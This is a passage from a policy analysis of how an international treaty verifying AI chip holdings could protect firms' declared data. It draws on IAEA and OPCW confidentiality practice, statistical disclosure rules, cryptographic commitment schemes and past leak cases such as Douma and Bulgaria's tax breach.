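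Several of the IAEA's techniques let inspectors check something sensitive without taking the details away:

- **Design papers stay in the country.** A government can ask the agency to examine especially sensitive design information on its own premises. The papers normally remain at the facility under an IAEA seal, so inspectors can return to them and see whether anyone has opened the container.
- **Inspectors measure around a secret process.** A government can ask for a separate accounting area around a commercially sensitive step. Inspectors then measure the material that enters and leaves. For compute, they could count the chips going into and out of a hall without studying A's network design.
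- **The site limits what inspectors see.** Under "managed access", a government and the agency agree on ways to protect commercial or other sensitive information during a visit. These arrangements must still allow the agency to obtain credible assurance that nothing is hidden.

American nuclear firms can take part in such decisions by asking their regulator, the NRC, to keep especially sensitive information from being physically sent to the IAEA. They must identify the document and give full reasons. The NRC then weighs the firm's competitive position against the US commitment to cooperate with the IAEA. A compute law could let A make the same request for its network diagrams, which would give it more influence than it would have over an OPCW class.

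The IAEA can also compare two countries' records without showing either country the other's declaration. Under the Additional Protocol, exporters of specified nuclear equipment report their shipments every quarter, and the agency can ask the importing country to confirm them. A compute secretariat could do the same with chips. If one country reported shipping 40,000 chips and the importer confirmed only 30,000, the secretariat would know to ask about the other 10,000.

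Other governments get mostly conclusions from the IAEA. The agency sends the results of an inspection to the inspected country's government, normally within 60 days, and summarises its findings for the Board each year. It doesn't report directly to the firm that runs the facility. Under the same rule, A would have to hear from its national authority whether inspectors had found 60,000 chips or only 58,000.

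Outsiders can struggle to judge conclusions without the evidence behind them. FDD (2017), a paper from a Washington think tank, argues that the IAEA's annual report no longer shows clearly whether inspectors met their goals for individual facilities and countries. According to the paper, it is also hard to tell how the problems mentioned in the report affect the overall conclusions. The paper acknowledges that the agency has to protect confidential information, but calls for it to give governments more insight into how it reaches its findings.

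### Checking by other governments and exposure to them

Suppose the invented country leaves A's 40,000-chip site out of its declaration, and a rival government has satellite images of it. Under OPCW-style rules, the rival can request the list of declared sites, notice the gap and ask for an explanation. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the Chemical Weapons Convention allows it to demand a "challenge inspection" at short notice. No government did so in the Convention's first 25 years, but a government considering an omission still has to worry about the possibility.

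Under IAEA-style rules, the rival could send its images to the secretariat, which bases its conclusions on all the information available to it. But the rival wouldn't know whether the site was on the list, and the secretariat couldn't disclose this. So to be sure of exposing an omission, the rival would have to hand over images of every large data centre it knew about. Intelligence agencies would be reluctant to do that. The result would also depend on whether the secretariat had enough good analysts and was independent enough to accuse a powerful member.

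Under the open model, more people check A's data, but mostly in countries with good intelligence services. Many governments could receive the data but have no satellite images to compare it with, so they would add to the risk of a leak and contribute little to verification.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 states parties. If the other 192 governments each held a copy of A's chip count and had an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be

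1 − 0.99^192 ≈ 85%

With 35 recipients, the size of the IAEA's Board, the chance would be about 30%. The 1% figure is invented, and the real risks would be neither equal nor independent. But small risks add up quickly when so many governments hold the same file. The closed model avoids most of this exposure, though not the risk of a break-in at the secretariat.

Part of the case for IAEA-style secrecy is weaker for compute. The Additional Protocol's managed access is partly meant to stop the spread of knowledge that could help someone build a nuclear weapon, but knowing that A has 60,000 chips doesn't help anyone make a chip. The commercial and military reasons for secrecy still apply, but they vary a lot between fields of the declaration, so a compute treaty doesn't have to choose one model for all of them.

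Addresses are the most useful field for other governments because they can notice that a site has been left out only if they have a list of sites. Exact chip counts are much less useful to them. Suppose A's largest site holds 80,000 H100s and A declares 60,000. A rival that estimated the site's power from satellite images could expect an 80% range of about 57,000 to 112,000 chips, using Epoch AI's error factor of 1.4 for power. The declared figure is inside that range, so the rival couldn't tell that 20,000 chips were missing, although inspectors in the building could find out by counting.

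This suggests giving other governments the site lists but keeping the counts at the secretariat, which can send inspectors. A government with an informant at A, or with the chip maker's sales records, would lose a useful way to check the counts, but it could still pass its evidence to the secretariat.

One objection to sharing site lists is that addresses help a military planner more than counts do, and the list would expose operator C's harder-to-find site more than operator A's. Leaving small sites off would protect C, but it would also make small sites the best place to hide chips. The list should therefore include C's address and go only to governments with adequate security.

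The second objection is that major powers may not trust a secretariat with the counts. The United States and China might want to exchange details of their largest clusters directly, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with weapons sites under START I. They could agree to that between themselves without giving A's chip count to more than 190 other governments.

### Classifying operator A's report

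The table applies this mixed approach to A's report on its largest site. The treaty in this example verifies who owns chips and where they are, not what they compute. The classes are assigned using the OPCW's harm tests, and the recipients are a proposal.

| Information in A's report | Class | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner, facility operator | Unclassified | Secretariat and states parties |
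| Site address | Unclassified for A, Protected for C | Secretariat and states parties with adequate security |
| Power capacity of the whole site, rounded | Unclassified | Secretariat and states parties |
| Planned buildings | Unclassified | Secretariat and states parties, if the treaty covers future sites |
| Chip model and count | Protected | Secretariat staff who check the declaration; states parties get only the national total |
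| Serial numbers | Highly Protected | Named secretariat staff |
| Planned chip orders and delivery dates | Highly Protected | Named secretariat staff, and only if the treaty requires advance notice |
| Utilisation, customers | None, because the authority doesn't send them | National authority only |
| Network diagrams, security arrangements | Treated as Highly Protected during a visit | Inspectors who need them, at the site |

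If the national authority followed the American marking policy, it would change "Unclassified" to "Protected" throughout the table. The secretariat would then store A's address differently, but the same governments would still receive it.

Serial numbers are the hardest field to place. They would be safest in a locked cabinet at the site, where inspectors could compare a sample with the chips in the racks. But two countries could then move the same chips between visits and both show them to inspectors. The secretariat needs serial numbers from both countries to notice the duplicates. Its central file would be very valuable to smugglers, so few people should be able to open it.

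Utilisation and customer data don't help establish who owns the chips or where they are, so under an ownership treaty the national authority should leave both fields out of the declaration, even if it collects them for its own purposes. A treaty that also limited what developers may train would need some information about use, and the minimum-information rule would then allow the secretariat to ask for more.

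Guard schedules, alarm layouts and detailed network diagrams should never leave the site. The secretariat can use a short description to find out whether 60,000 chips form one cluster, and an inspector can compare that description with the diagram during a visit. The national authority doesn't need copies either. It could ask A on its form to confirm that the documents exist and are up to date, so that a leak from the authority wouldn't reveal the alarm layout to burglars.

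A controls the papers that stay at the site, so it could replace a diagram before an inspection. An IAEA-style seal on the cabinet would show if someone had opened it. A would need to open the cabinet to update the papers, so the rules should require A to report each opening and keep the old version until the next visit.

Since a class doesn't limit who receives the data, the treaty has to do so in its own words. The core of the rules might read:

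> (1) The class of information determines how the Secretariat stores, copies and transmits it, not who receives it.
>
> (2) The Secretariat shall give each State Party the name, owner, facility operator and rounded power capacity of every declared site. If independent assessors find a State Party's security adequate, the Secretariat shall also give it the address of every declared site.
>
> (3) The Secretariat shall not give a State Party another state's firm-level chip models, chip counts, serial numbers or delivery plans, except under paragraph (4).
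>
> (4) If the Secretariat reports a discrepancy at a site, the Council may, by a two-thirds vote, let its members examine the chip model and count for that site at the Secretariat's offices.
>
> (5) Only the state that supplied information may lower that information's class. That state shall set an end date for each class when it files.

Paragraph (4) corresponds to the exception for the IAEA's Board, but with tighter limits. It lets governments see the figures behind an accusation against the invented country before they vote on it. If the limits were looser, B's government could allege a discrepancy at A's largest site just to learn the chip count. Requiring a report from the secretariat makes this harder. Members can read the figures only at the secretariat's offices, so copies don't go to every capital.

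The two-thirds vote also has a drawback. If the country under suspicion had enough allies on the Council, they could block the examination, and the other members would have to accept or reject the secretariat's report without seeing the figures. A simple majority would make blocking harder, but it would also make it easier for rivals to use a minor discrepancy to look at A's data.

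## Sending less than the full record

A government that doesn't trust the receiving body with A's chip count can try to satisfy the treaty by sending only a national total, a list of sites under code numbers, or a cryptographic commitment (a short string of characters that fixes the full record without revealing it). The OPCW's rules let it require only the minimum information it needs, which favours such methods, but each one deprives inspectors of something they would use.

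### National totals

A national total of 185,000 chips doesn't identify any firm, but operator B can subtract its own 60,000 and learn that operator A has at most 125,000. That limit is within about 4% of A's actual count, much closer than an outsider could get from A's power use.

Statistical offices have long had this problem, because a table of turnover by industry and region often has cells with only two or three firms. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) gives three rules for deciding when a total is unsafe to publish. *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data* (Linehan and Dineen) lists the same three for Ireland's statistics office.

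- **Minimum count.** A total is unsafe if fewer than a set number of firms contribute to it, usually three. With two firms, each could subtract its own figure and get the other's exactly.
- **Dominance.** A total is unsafe if the *n* largest firms make up more than *k* percent of it.
- **P-percent.** A total is unsafe if the second-largest firm could use it to estimate the largest firm's figure to within *p* percent.

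For the p-percent rule, the office subtracts the two largest firms' figures from the total and compares the remainder with the largest figure. With *p* set at 10, the total of 185,000 fails:

185,000 − 120,000 − 60,000 = 5,000, which is less than 10% of 120,000 (12,000)

The values of *k* and *p* in the table are illustrative, since each office chooses its own.

| Rule | Figure for the invented country | Result |
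|---|---|---|
| Minimum count of three firms | 3 firms | Safe |
| Dominance, largest firm above 90% | 65% | Safe |
| Dominance, two largest firms above 90% | 97% | Unsafe |
| P-percent, with *p* = 10 | 5,000 chips left over, 12,000 needed | Unsafe |

The first two tests miss the danger because they don't account for what B already knows. Hundepool and colleagues prefer the p-percent rule to the two-firm dominance rule, which withholds some totals unnecessarily. Suppose two operators had 52,000 and 50,000 chips in a country with 110,000. By subtracting its own chips from the total, the second could work out only that the first had fewer than 60,000, which is 15% above the actual number. The dominance rule would still withhold that total, but the p-percent rule would allow it.

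The office has to count firms, not sites. A's three sites would satisfy a minimum of three even if A were the only operator in the country. The EU's data-centre database has this weakness, because its minimum for publishing an average is three data centres, which could all belong to one company. Even three separate firms may be too few if two of them share information. A consultant who worked for both A and B could work out that C has exactly 5,000 chips. If the office thought this likely, it would require four firms.

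Firms can also waive their protection. A might not mind doing so, since outsiders already know roughly how big it is. But the national authority would need B's consent as well. With only A's waiver, the total would still be unsafe at *p* = 10, because A could subtract its own chips and work out that B has fewer than 65,000, which is only 8% above B's true count.

The authority should keep its value of *p* secret, as Hundepool and colleagues insist. Suppose it announced that it used *p* = 4, which the total of 185,000 just passes. B would then know that the operators other than A and B together have at least 4% as many chips as A. The 125,000 chips that don't belong to B must therefore be at least 1.04 times A's count, so A could have at most 120,192. Publishing *p* would cut B's error from 5,000 chips to 192.

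Few countries have many large operators, so most national totals for AI chips would probably fail the p-percent test. A treaty that gives other governments only national totals therefore protects A less than it appears to, at least once B learns the total.

Rounding the total limits what B can learn about A. If the country rounds to the nearest 50,000, it declares 200,000, and B can conclude only that A has fewer than 165,000 chips. Rounding also hides some changes between filings. If the country filed exact totals every 90 days and its total rose from 185,000 to 205,000, B could infer that A had probably added 20,000 chips, provided B had bought none itself. With rounding, the country would declare 200,000 both times. But it could also go from 185,000 to almost 225,000 without changing its declaration, adding nearly 40,000 chips, as many as A's second-largest site holds.

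The secretariat could instead publish one total for several countries. It would have to withhold at least two of the national figures, because anyone could work out a single missing figure by subtracting the others from the total. Statisticians call withholding the additional figure secondary suppression.

Inspectors can do little with only a total. They could check it against exporters' reports, but if the figures didn't match, they wouldn't know which building to visit. They also couldn't tell whether the 185,000 chips formed one cluster or 37 clusters of 5,000, which matters a great deal if the treaty limits large training runs.

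### Site codes

A coded list has a row for each site, with a code number in place of the name and address. Only the national authority holds the key that links code numbers to sites. If B keeps all its chips in one building, the invented country's list has five rows, with 60,000, 60,000, 40,000, 20,000 and 5,000 chips. The secretariat can see how large each site is and follow it from one filing to the next.

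As with the OPCW's facility codes, the largest sites are identifiable by their size. Anyone who knows that A and B own the two largest sites learns both counts from the two rows of 60,000, even without knowing which row belongs to which owner.

European statisticians faced the same difficulty with the Community Innovation Survey, which asks firms about research and new products. Before giving researchers records of individual firms with the names removed, they considered whether someone could recognise a firm from its industry, region and size, or from one extreme figure such as its exports. Hundepool and colleagues describe a test that treats a firm as exposed if too few others in the file resemble it. The remedies include deleting a revealing field, such as the country of a firm's head office, and replacing the figures of similar firms with their average.

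Averages work badly in a list of five sites. If the authority averaged the three largest, each would be listed with about 53,300 chips, and an inspector who counted 60,000 at one of them couldn't tell whether the declaration was false. Size bands have a similar problem, because a government could hide chips inside a band. A list of several hundred sites would need less blurring, at least for the small and medium ones.

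Location can also identify a site. If A's largest site is the only big data centre in the north of the country, listing its region as "north" identifies it. Serial numbers would reveal the owner to the chip maker, which knows what it sold to whom. The authority must also generate the codes at random. If it computed them from operators' names with a known formula, anyone could run the formula on a list of operators and compare the results with the codes.

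A code hides a site's location only until inspectors visit, after which they can link the address to every past filing under that code. The authority could issue new codes every quarter, but then the secretariat could no longer track a site over time.

Codes also make it easier for a dishonest government to cheat. Suppose inspectors ask to see one of the two 60,000-chip rows this year and the other next year. Only the authority knows which building each row refers to, so it could show them the same building twice or send them to one that was never on the list. Inspectors need some assurance that the authority fixed the key matching codes to buildings before it knew which row they would choose.

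### How a commitment works

Cryptographers call a method that provides this assurance a commitment scheme. It must hide the record until the state chooses to reveal it, and stop the state from changing the record in the meantime. The simplest version uses a hash function, an algorithm that turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a hash, often 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a small change gives a completely different one. If the function is secure, nobody can feasibly recover an unpredictable file from its hash or find two files with the same hash.

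In 1990, the physicist Richard Garwin proposed using commitments to declare NATO and Soviet forces in Europe, according to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025). *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) applied the idea to warheads. Philippe, Glaser and Felten designed the most detailed version for a whole declaration in 2019, with North Korea in mind, and describe it in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*. The United States wanted a complete list of nuclear sites at the start of talks, but North Korea feared that the list would become a target map if the talks collapsed. Under the scheme, North Korea would hand over one hash of the whole declaration, then reveal the sites gradually as the talks advanced.

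A single hash of one large file would force the state to reveal everything or nothing. Philippe and colleagues therefore arrange the hashes in a tree, which works like this with four sites:

1. The state hashes each site's record separately, which gives four hashes.
2. It joins the hashes of sites 1 and 2 and hashes the result, then does the same for sites 3 and 4.
3. It joins those two hashes and hashes them again. The result is the top hash, the only thing it sends at first.
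4. To open site 4 later, it reveals that site's record, the hash of site 3, and the combined hash of sites 1 and 2. Inspectors repeat the calculation and check that they reach the same top hash.

Inspectors learn nothing about the other three sites. The method also works for large registries, since a state with 400 records would supply only nine extra hashes to open any one of them.

A state can also open a single record in stages. In the nuclear version, the outer layer gives a site's location and status, along with a hash of an inner layer that holds the inventory. A compute authority could reveal A's address when inspectors plan a visit and the chip count just before they arrive. The state would file every 90 days and sign each top hash together with the previous one. If the state later rewrote its January 2027 record, the chain of hashes would no longer match.

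### Salting

A hash hides a record only if nobody can guess the record's contents, and registry entries are easy to guess. Suppose a rival knows A's address and the format of the form, but not the chip model or count. With five possible models and any count up to 200,000, there are a million possible records. The rival can hash all of them on a laptop within seconds and see which one matches A's hash.

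The state can prevent such guessing by adding a salt, a long random number, to the record before hashing it. With a 256-bit salt, the rival would have to try about 2^256 numbers for each possible record, which no computer could do. When the state opens the record, it also reveals the salt so that inspectors can repeat the hash. Each record needs its own salt, because if the authority used one for the whole registry, opening C's record would let inspectors guess A's.

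*BLS-MT-ZKP* (2024), a paper on digital credentials, salts each field separately instead of salting the whole record, and places the salted hashes in the same kind of tree. A's chip count could then be opened while its planned orders stayed hidden. In the nuclear scheme, each record also contains a random number from the inspecting side, which proves that the state made the commitment after receiving that number, not years earlier.

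If each country salts its serial numbers differently before hashing them, the same number produces unrelated hashes, and the secretariat can't spot duplicates. If all countries shared one secret salt, the hashes would match, but anyone who obtained the salt could guess the serial numbers because they follow a pattern. Hashing therefore makes a central file of serial numbers safer, but the file still needs to be guarded.

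### Opening a sample

Suppose a larger country commits to 400 site records, of which 20 are false. Inspectors pick 60 at random, the authority opens them, and inspectors visit each site. The first record they pick has a 380 in 400 chance of being true. If it is, the next has a 379 in 399 chance, and so on through 60 picks. The chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (380/400 × 379/399 × … × 321/341) ≈ 96%

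The authority would reveal 15% of its records and still run a high risk of having its false records detected. Detection depends on the visits, because an opened record contains only what the state wrote down. If inspectors recognised a false record only 80% of the time, the chance of detection would fall to about 93%. If they stayed in The Hague and made no visits, it would be close to zero.

The method is much less likely to catch a few large lies. Opening 60 records would find at least one of five false records about 56% of the time, and would find a single false record only 15% of the time. A government that wanted to hide 20,000 chips would therefore do best to put them all at one site. Inspectors should open the records of the largest sites every time and sample the rest. This reveals little, because outsiders already know the most about the largest sites.

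Neither side should control which sites are selected. North Korea might prefer to begin with sites that others already know about, as Philippe and colleagues acknowledge, but a random choice would give inspectors more confidence. Patton and Podvig (2025) suggest a fair way to choose. *Verification Without a Treaty*, their report for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a state that promises to limit its deployed missiles and periodically shows that some silos are empty. Public random numbers determine which silos it opens to satellites. Such numbers could also select data centres, provided the state sends its top hash before the numbers are published.

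Repeated sampling gradually reveals more of the registry. If inspectors opened a new 15% sample every 90 days, they would have seen about 48% of the sites after four rounds. Sampling protects small countries even less, because opening two of the invented country's five records would reveal 40% of its registry at once.

Zero-knowledge proofs could reduce the number of openings. They let someone prove a statement about hidden data without revealing anything else. Perry and Zhukov combine them with commitments so that a state can show it has stayed within a warhead limit while keeping its inventory secret. A compute authority could similarly prove that no committed site exceeds the treaty's limit, or that 400 hidden counts add up to the declared total. B could still subtract its own chips from that total to learn how many the others hold.

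The secretariat can't open a record by itself, so the hash is useless if a government refuses to help or has lost the salt. The treaty should count both as violations, because otherwise a government with a false record could claim to have lost the salt. A government that leaves the treaty can also keep its unopened records secret. That may persuade a nervous state to join, but it would leave the other members with much less information than a full declaration would.

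### How long a hash stays secure

A national authority can't recall a top hash after sending it, so the hash function has to stay secure for as long as the data has to stay secret. In 2017, researchers found two different files with the same hash under SHA-1, a once common standard. A state that could do the same with its declaration could prepare a true version and a false one, then later reveal whichever suited it. Philippe and colleagues suggest letting each side choose a hash function and combining the two, so that the commitment is secure if either function is. They also suggest making new commitments if doubts arise about the old ones.

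Recent news makes this precaution more attractive. On 2 December 2026, American agencies warned that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use, though Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that the weaknesses did not affect the government's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The move to those standards concerns digital signatures and the exchange of encryption keys (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, 2026). A plain hash commitment uses neither, but a state would sign its commitments and encrypt the records it opens, so those parts of the system should use the new standards from the start.

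A longer salt gives the secrets extra protection. If the salt is 512 bits and the hash is 256, almost every possible chip count has some salt that produces the hash the state sent. Even someone who learned to reverse the function in 2047 would probably find a matching salt for 60,000 chips and another for 80,000, and couldn't tell which count was real.

### Missing sites and false reports

A commitment can't show that the record lists every site, and neither can a total or a coded list. Inspectors draw their 60 sites from the 400 in the record, so a 401st that the government left out can't be selected. Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared clusters, whether at hidden sites or inside known data centres, as a separate task.

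As a partial solution, Philippe and colleagues divide North Korea into 151,200 grid squares, each about a mile across, and give every square a place in the tree. They expect only 100 to 200 squares to contain a site, and the rest hold a commitment to "nothing here". If the United States suspected a site, it would send the coordinates, and North Korea would have to reveal what it had declared for that square. Inspectors would visit if North Korea had declared the square empty, but could wait if it had declared a site there.

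For compute, a rival could ask about A's 40,000-chip site this way without handing over its satellite images or receiving the full site list. The treaty would need to limit the number of questions, since a government that could ask about every square would learn the whole map. Each square would also need room for several entries, because different operators' data centres often stand side by side. The method works only for places that someone already suspects, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that covert data centres may be hard to detect.

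None of the three methods can show that the original report was true. If A reports 60,000 chips and has 80,000, an honest national authority will add the wrong number to its total, enter it under a code or commit to it. A zero-knowledge proof based on that number will be mathematically valid. Finding the other 20,000 still takes an inspection or the chip maker's sales records. But if the authority requires A to sign its report and commits to the signed copy, inspectors who open the record can at least see whether the false figure came from A or from the government.

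## Responding when data leak

A commitment can't reveal a chip count while the state keeps the salt secret, but any record that a state sends in full can leak through a secretariat employee, a foreign ministry that received a copy, or a hacker. Operator A needs to hear about a leak quickly because it may still be able to prevent some of the damage. For example, if thieves learn the route of a chip shipment, A can change it, but only before the lorry leaves.

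### From suspicion to report

Under the OPCW's confidentiality policy, any unauthorised disclosure is a breach, regardless of intent or harm. Ignoring the handling rules in a way that creates a clear risk of disclosure is also a violation. An inspector who left an unencrypted laptop on a train would therefore have broken the rules even if nobody opened it.

The Director-General must investigate if the known facts support a reasonable belief that someone violated their confidentiality obligations, or if a state alleges a breach. Even a weak allegation gets a preliminary review, but the Director-General can close the case if the evidence, even if true, wouldn't show a violation.

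A firm can't make the allegation itself, although it may well be the first to notice the leak. Firm A might hear that firm B's sales staff are quoting A's utilisation to customers, or find that a supplier already knows the size of its next order. Firm A would then have to persuade its national authority to complain. A compute secretariat could make leaks easier to trace by marking each copy it gives out, for example with tiny differences in spacing. It shouldn't vary the numbers, a common way to catch leakers, because it would then be sending governments false declarations.

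Once the Director-General decides to investigate, the states and staff involved must be told immediately in writing. The policy doesn't require anyone to tell the firm. If there is enough evidence of a breach that affects a state, the Director-General also informs the Executive Council, the 41 governments that supervise the secretariat. The Director-General gives the council details only with that state's consent.

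Investigators can collect documents, interview staff in confidence and ask a state how it handled the information. They may also consult industry representatives, but only those a state has nominated. They may not coerce anyone into answering. During the investigation, the Director-General can suspend an employee or cut off their access to certain files. If the evidence points to a government, the Director-General can only propose interim measures to the Executive Council.

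An investigation that takes more than three months requires a progress report. The final report has a full version for those directly involved and a version without confidential details for any state that asks. A state couldn't wait for a progress report to learn that a transfer notice had been stolen. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let states file these notices as little as 14 days before a shipment, so the chips could have moved or disappeared well before the first progress report.

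### Punishment and disputes

Staff who break the rules face discipline under the OPCW's staff regulations and can appeal. For former staff, the penalties are a written censure, a ban on working for the OPCW again and the loss of financial entitlements, such as those from its provident fund.

Prosecution is harder because the Director-General must first waive the employee's immunity. The policy allows a waiver only in serious cases, after an investigation has established that a particular person was responsible and that damage resulted.

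Under the OPCW's Confidentiality Annex, the organisation is not liable for breaches by its staff. A state that is unhappy with an investigation can take its dispute to the Confidentiality Commission. The Commission has 20 members, four from each of the OPCW's five regions, who serve in a personal capacity. It also hears disputes between two states that choose to use it.

The Commission begins with mediation. If that fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations. It can give a binding ruling only when two states have agreed to one in advance, so it can't give one in a dispute between a state and the secretariat. Firms can't bring cases to the Commission.

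The Commission has very probably never decided a dispute. OPCW (2016) stated that nobody had called on it since its creation in 1997. Later evidence is less direct. Melono (2024), in *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, described the members as well equipped to act "if called upon" and introduced that year's exercise, a mock case. OPCW (2025), a Conference record, mentions the Commission's latest meeting and three new appointments but no dispute. Breaches may be rare, or governments may settle them privately or see little point in asking for non-binding advice.

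### The Douma investigation

The best-documented OPCW breach concerns an attack in April 2018 that killed dozens of people in Douma, a Syrian town then held by rebels. In March 2019, an OPCW fact-finding team found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Much of the later argument was about two gas cylinders found at the scene. If they had fallen from an aircraft, the Syrian government was almost certainly responsible, because the rebels had no aircraft.

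In May 2019, a group of academics published an internal OPCW engineering assessment of the cylinders on its website. The Director-General opened an investigation in July, put the deputy in charge and hired outside investigators. The investigators interviewed 29 people and examined emails and other electronic records. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) followed in February. It identifies the two suspects, both former inspectors by then, only as A and B.

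Inspector A had helped the team in Syria and later wrote the assessment. According to the report, he continued to work on the assessment with university professors after his team leader had told him not to contact outsiders. He gave the professors a USB drive that he said contained only open-source material. A forensic examination found documents and images on it that the OPCW had classified as Highly Protected, its highest classification. He also showed the assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it.

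Inspector B left the OPCW in August 2018 but kept discussing Highly Protected information about Douma with its staff, some of whom had no need to know it. The investigators found that both men had committed serious and deliberate breaches, but couldn't establish who had sent the assessment to the website. Both inspectors had refused to cooperate, and Inspector A would not name the people he had given it to.

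The former inspectors maintain that they were trying to correct a misleading report. Inspector A concluded in his assessment that it was more likely that someone had placed the cylinders by hand than that an aircraft had dropped them. In January 2020 he told an informal meeting of Security Council members by video that the final report contradicted what the team had understood after its visits to Douma. Inspector B had complained by email in June 2018 that a draft of the interim report misrepresented the evidence. According to the OPCW, he later agreed in writing to the published version. Both men rejected the OPCW's description of their roles.

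The OPCW replied that most of the analysis took place after both men had stopped working on the case. In January 2023, a separate OPCW team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders. The finding about the USB drive doesn't depend on who was right about the cylinders, because the professors weren't authorised to see the drive's contents. But an organisation that investigates its own critics will struggle to convince those critics' supporters, even if it uses outside investigators.

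The OPCW responded with compulsory confidentiality training and yearly signed statements from staff that they know their obligations. It also began reviewing its rules and comparing them with those of six other international organisations. The report mentions no penalty for either inspector.

The leaked files concerned an alleged attack, not industrial data, and no firm was seeking compensation. The case is therefore a poor guide to how the OPCW would treat a stolen plant diagram. It is still a fair test of the OPCW's investigators, who could not make former staff talk.

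A compute inspector could easily end up in a similar dispute, for example after becoming convinced that A's largest site holds 80,000 chips and that senior colleagues have suppressed the finding. The treaty should let the inspector take the evidence to someone outside the chain of command who is cleared to see it, such as the panel that assesses the secretariat's security. Some dissenters would still go to the press, but they could no longer argue that they had no other option.

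### Hackers and accusing governments

Breach procedures designed for employees are of little use against a foreign intelligence service. In April 2018, Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian military intelligence officers beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague, with equipment in their hire car for breaking into its Wi-Fi network. The OPCW was then dealing with the suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, and the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England. Because the men had diplomatic passports, the Netherlands expelled them rather than prosecuting them, and it made the case public in October. Russia denied that they were on a hacking mission and called the trip routine.

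The Director-General could not discipline anyone or waive anyone's immunity. If a state appears responsible for a breach, the OPCW's policy requires that state to help the investigation and take appropriate legal action, but a government is unlikely to do this against its own spies. The Director-General can also raise the matter with the Executive Council, but Russia had a seat on it in 2018. Russia has since lost that seat and, according to the OPCW record, failed to win one for the term that began in May 2026.

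In a compute treaty, the states with the most chips would probably include those with the best hackers, and they would expect seats on the council. The treaty should therefore bar a state suspected of a breach from voting on interim measures. The choice of host country also matters, because the host's intelligence service stopped the attack in The Hague.

An accusation can damage a regime even if nobody proves a leak. For more than a decade, Iran has accused the IAEA of exposing Iranian nuclear scientists. After one of them was assassinated in January 2012, an Iranian diplomat suggested at the UN that the killers had used information from IAEA interviews. The agency denied releasing the scientist's name.

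The accusations became more serious after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iranian officials accused the IAEA and its head, Rafael Grossi, of helping Israel, and a law that took effect in July suspended Iran's cooperation with the agency. Grossi rejected the accusation, saying the IAEA report issued shortly before the attack contained little new information. The two sides agreed in September on a way to resume inspections, but in November the IAEA's Board passed a resolution against Iran, and Iran then declared the agreement void. It is unconfirmed whether either side changed its position on the alleged leaks during 2026.

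Outsiders can't easily judge whether the IAEA leaked information about Iranian sites to Israel, because the evidence consists of secret declarations and inspectors' notes. Israel also has its own spies in Iran, so its knowledge of a site doesn't show that the information came from the IAEA. Nor can the agency easily prove that none of its staff passed anything on. Access logs would help a little, since they could record who opened a file before an attack.

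A state with hidden chips could allege a leak just to keep inspectors out. A compute treaty should therefore require an investigation of every alleged leak, but the accuser should still have to meet its other obligations unless independent assessors find the secretariat's security inadequate. A government that believes its scientists are in danger may stop complying anyway, but the other members would then have a clear violation to respond to.

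### How Bulgaria lost incoming tax data

In 2019, a hacker broke into Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency, and the media received a large amount of the agency's data on 15 July. Tax Notes reports that the leak affected about 4 million living Bulgarians and 1.1 million who had died. The leaked data also included bank-account data that other governments had sent under the Common Reporting Standard.

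The Global Forum, the international body that oversees these exchanges, suspended them and sent security experts to Bulgaria. According to the OECD's *Statement on the data breach in the National Revenue Agency of Bulgaria* (2019), governments would not have to send data there until Bulgaria had fixed the problems and the experts were satisfied.

Some governments also needed a decision under their own law before they could stop sending data. The Swiss Federal Council suspended its transfers to Bulgaria on 20 September, days before the next batch was due (State Secretariat for International Finance, *Switzerland suspends AEOI with Bulgaria*, 2019). The leak had affected both Swiss residents with Bulgarian accounts and Bulgarian residents with Swiss accounts.

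Tax Notes describes all exchanges between Bulgaria and its partners as suspended, but Bulgaria kept sending data. Private Banker International lists it among 12 countries that sent account data to Switzerland that year and received none. Bulgaria also had to keep sending the reports in which large multinationals break down their income and tax by country, but it received none automatically, so its tax agency planned to request them from other governments under a separate agreement, according to Diacron Group's *Interim measures for non-reciprocal status for automatic exchange of CbC reports* (2020).

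Bulgaria was still waiting for the multinationals' reports in mid-December 2019, and the exact date when it began receiving data again is unconfirmed. A 2022 OECD peer review found that Bulgaria's partners had no concerns about how it received account data, which suggests that normal exchange had resumed by then.

A compute treaty could apply the same one-way rule to a government that has lost data until that government passes a new security assessment. Data from the country's own operators would remain as exposed as before, though, because the national authority would still hold it.

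A breach at the secretariat is much harder to handle, because if every state stopped sending firm-level data, inspectors would lose track of all new chips. Until the secretariat repaired its systems, states could instead send a national total and a new cryptographic commitment to the withheld data every 90 days. Inspectors could then open some of the withheld records and check whether anyone had used the interruption to hide a site.

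### Who would pay a harmed firm

Suppose someone at the secretariat leaks A's plan to buy 20,000 chips, and the supplier raises its price by 5%. At about $31,250 per chip, the H100 price implied by Scher and colleagues' 2025 figure, A would pay an extra

20,000 × $31,250 × 5% ≈ $31 million

Few inspectors could pay that much, even if the Director-General waived their immunity and A won in court. The organisation would owe nothing under an OPCW-style rule, which protects the member states that fund the secretariat. A few claims of this size would use up a large part of the OPCW's annual budget of roughly €80 million. The drawback is that neither the secretariat nor its members bear the cost of weak security.

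The OPCW's policy leaves compensation to individual states. In the United States, a provision of the chemical weapons act, 22 USC 6713, lets a firm sue the government for a taking of its property by OPCW staff, including inspectors, as well as by American officials. The firm must give a year's notice, during which the government seeks redress by diplomatic and other means.

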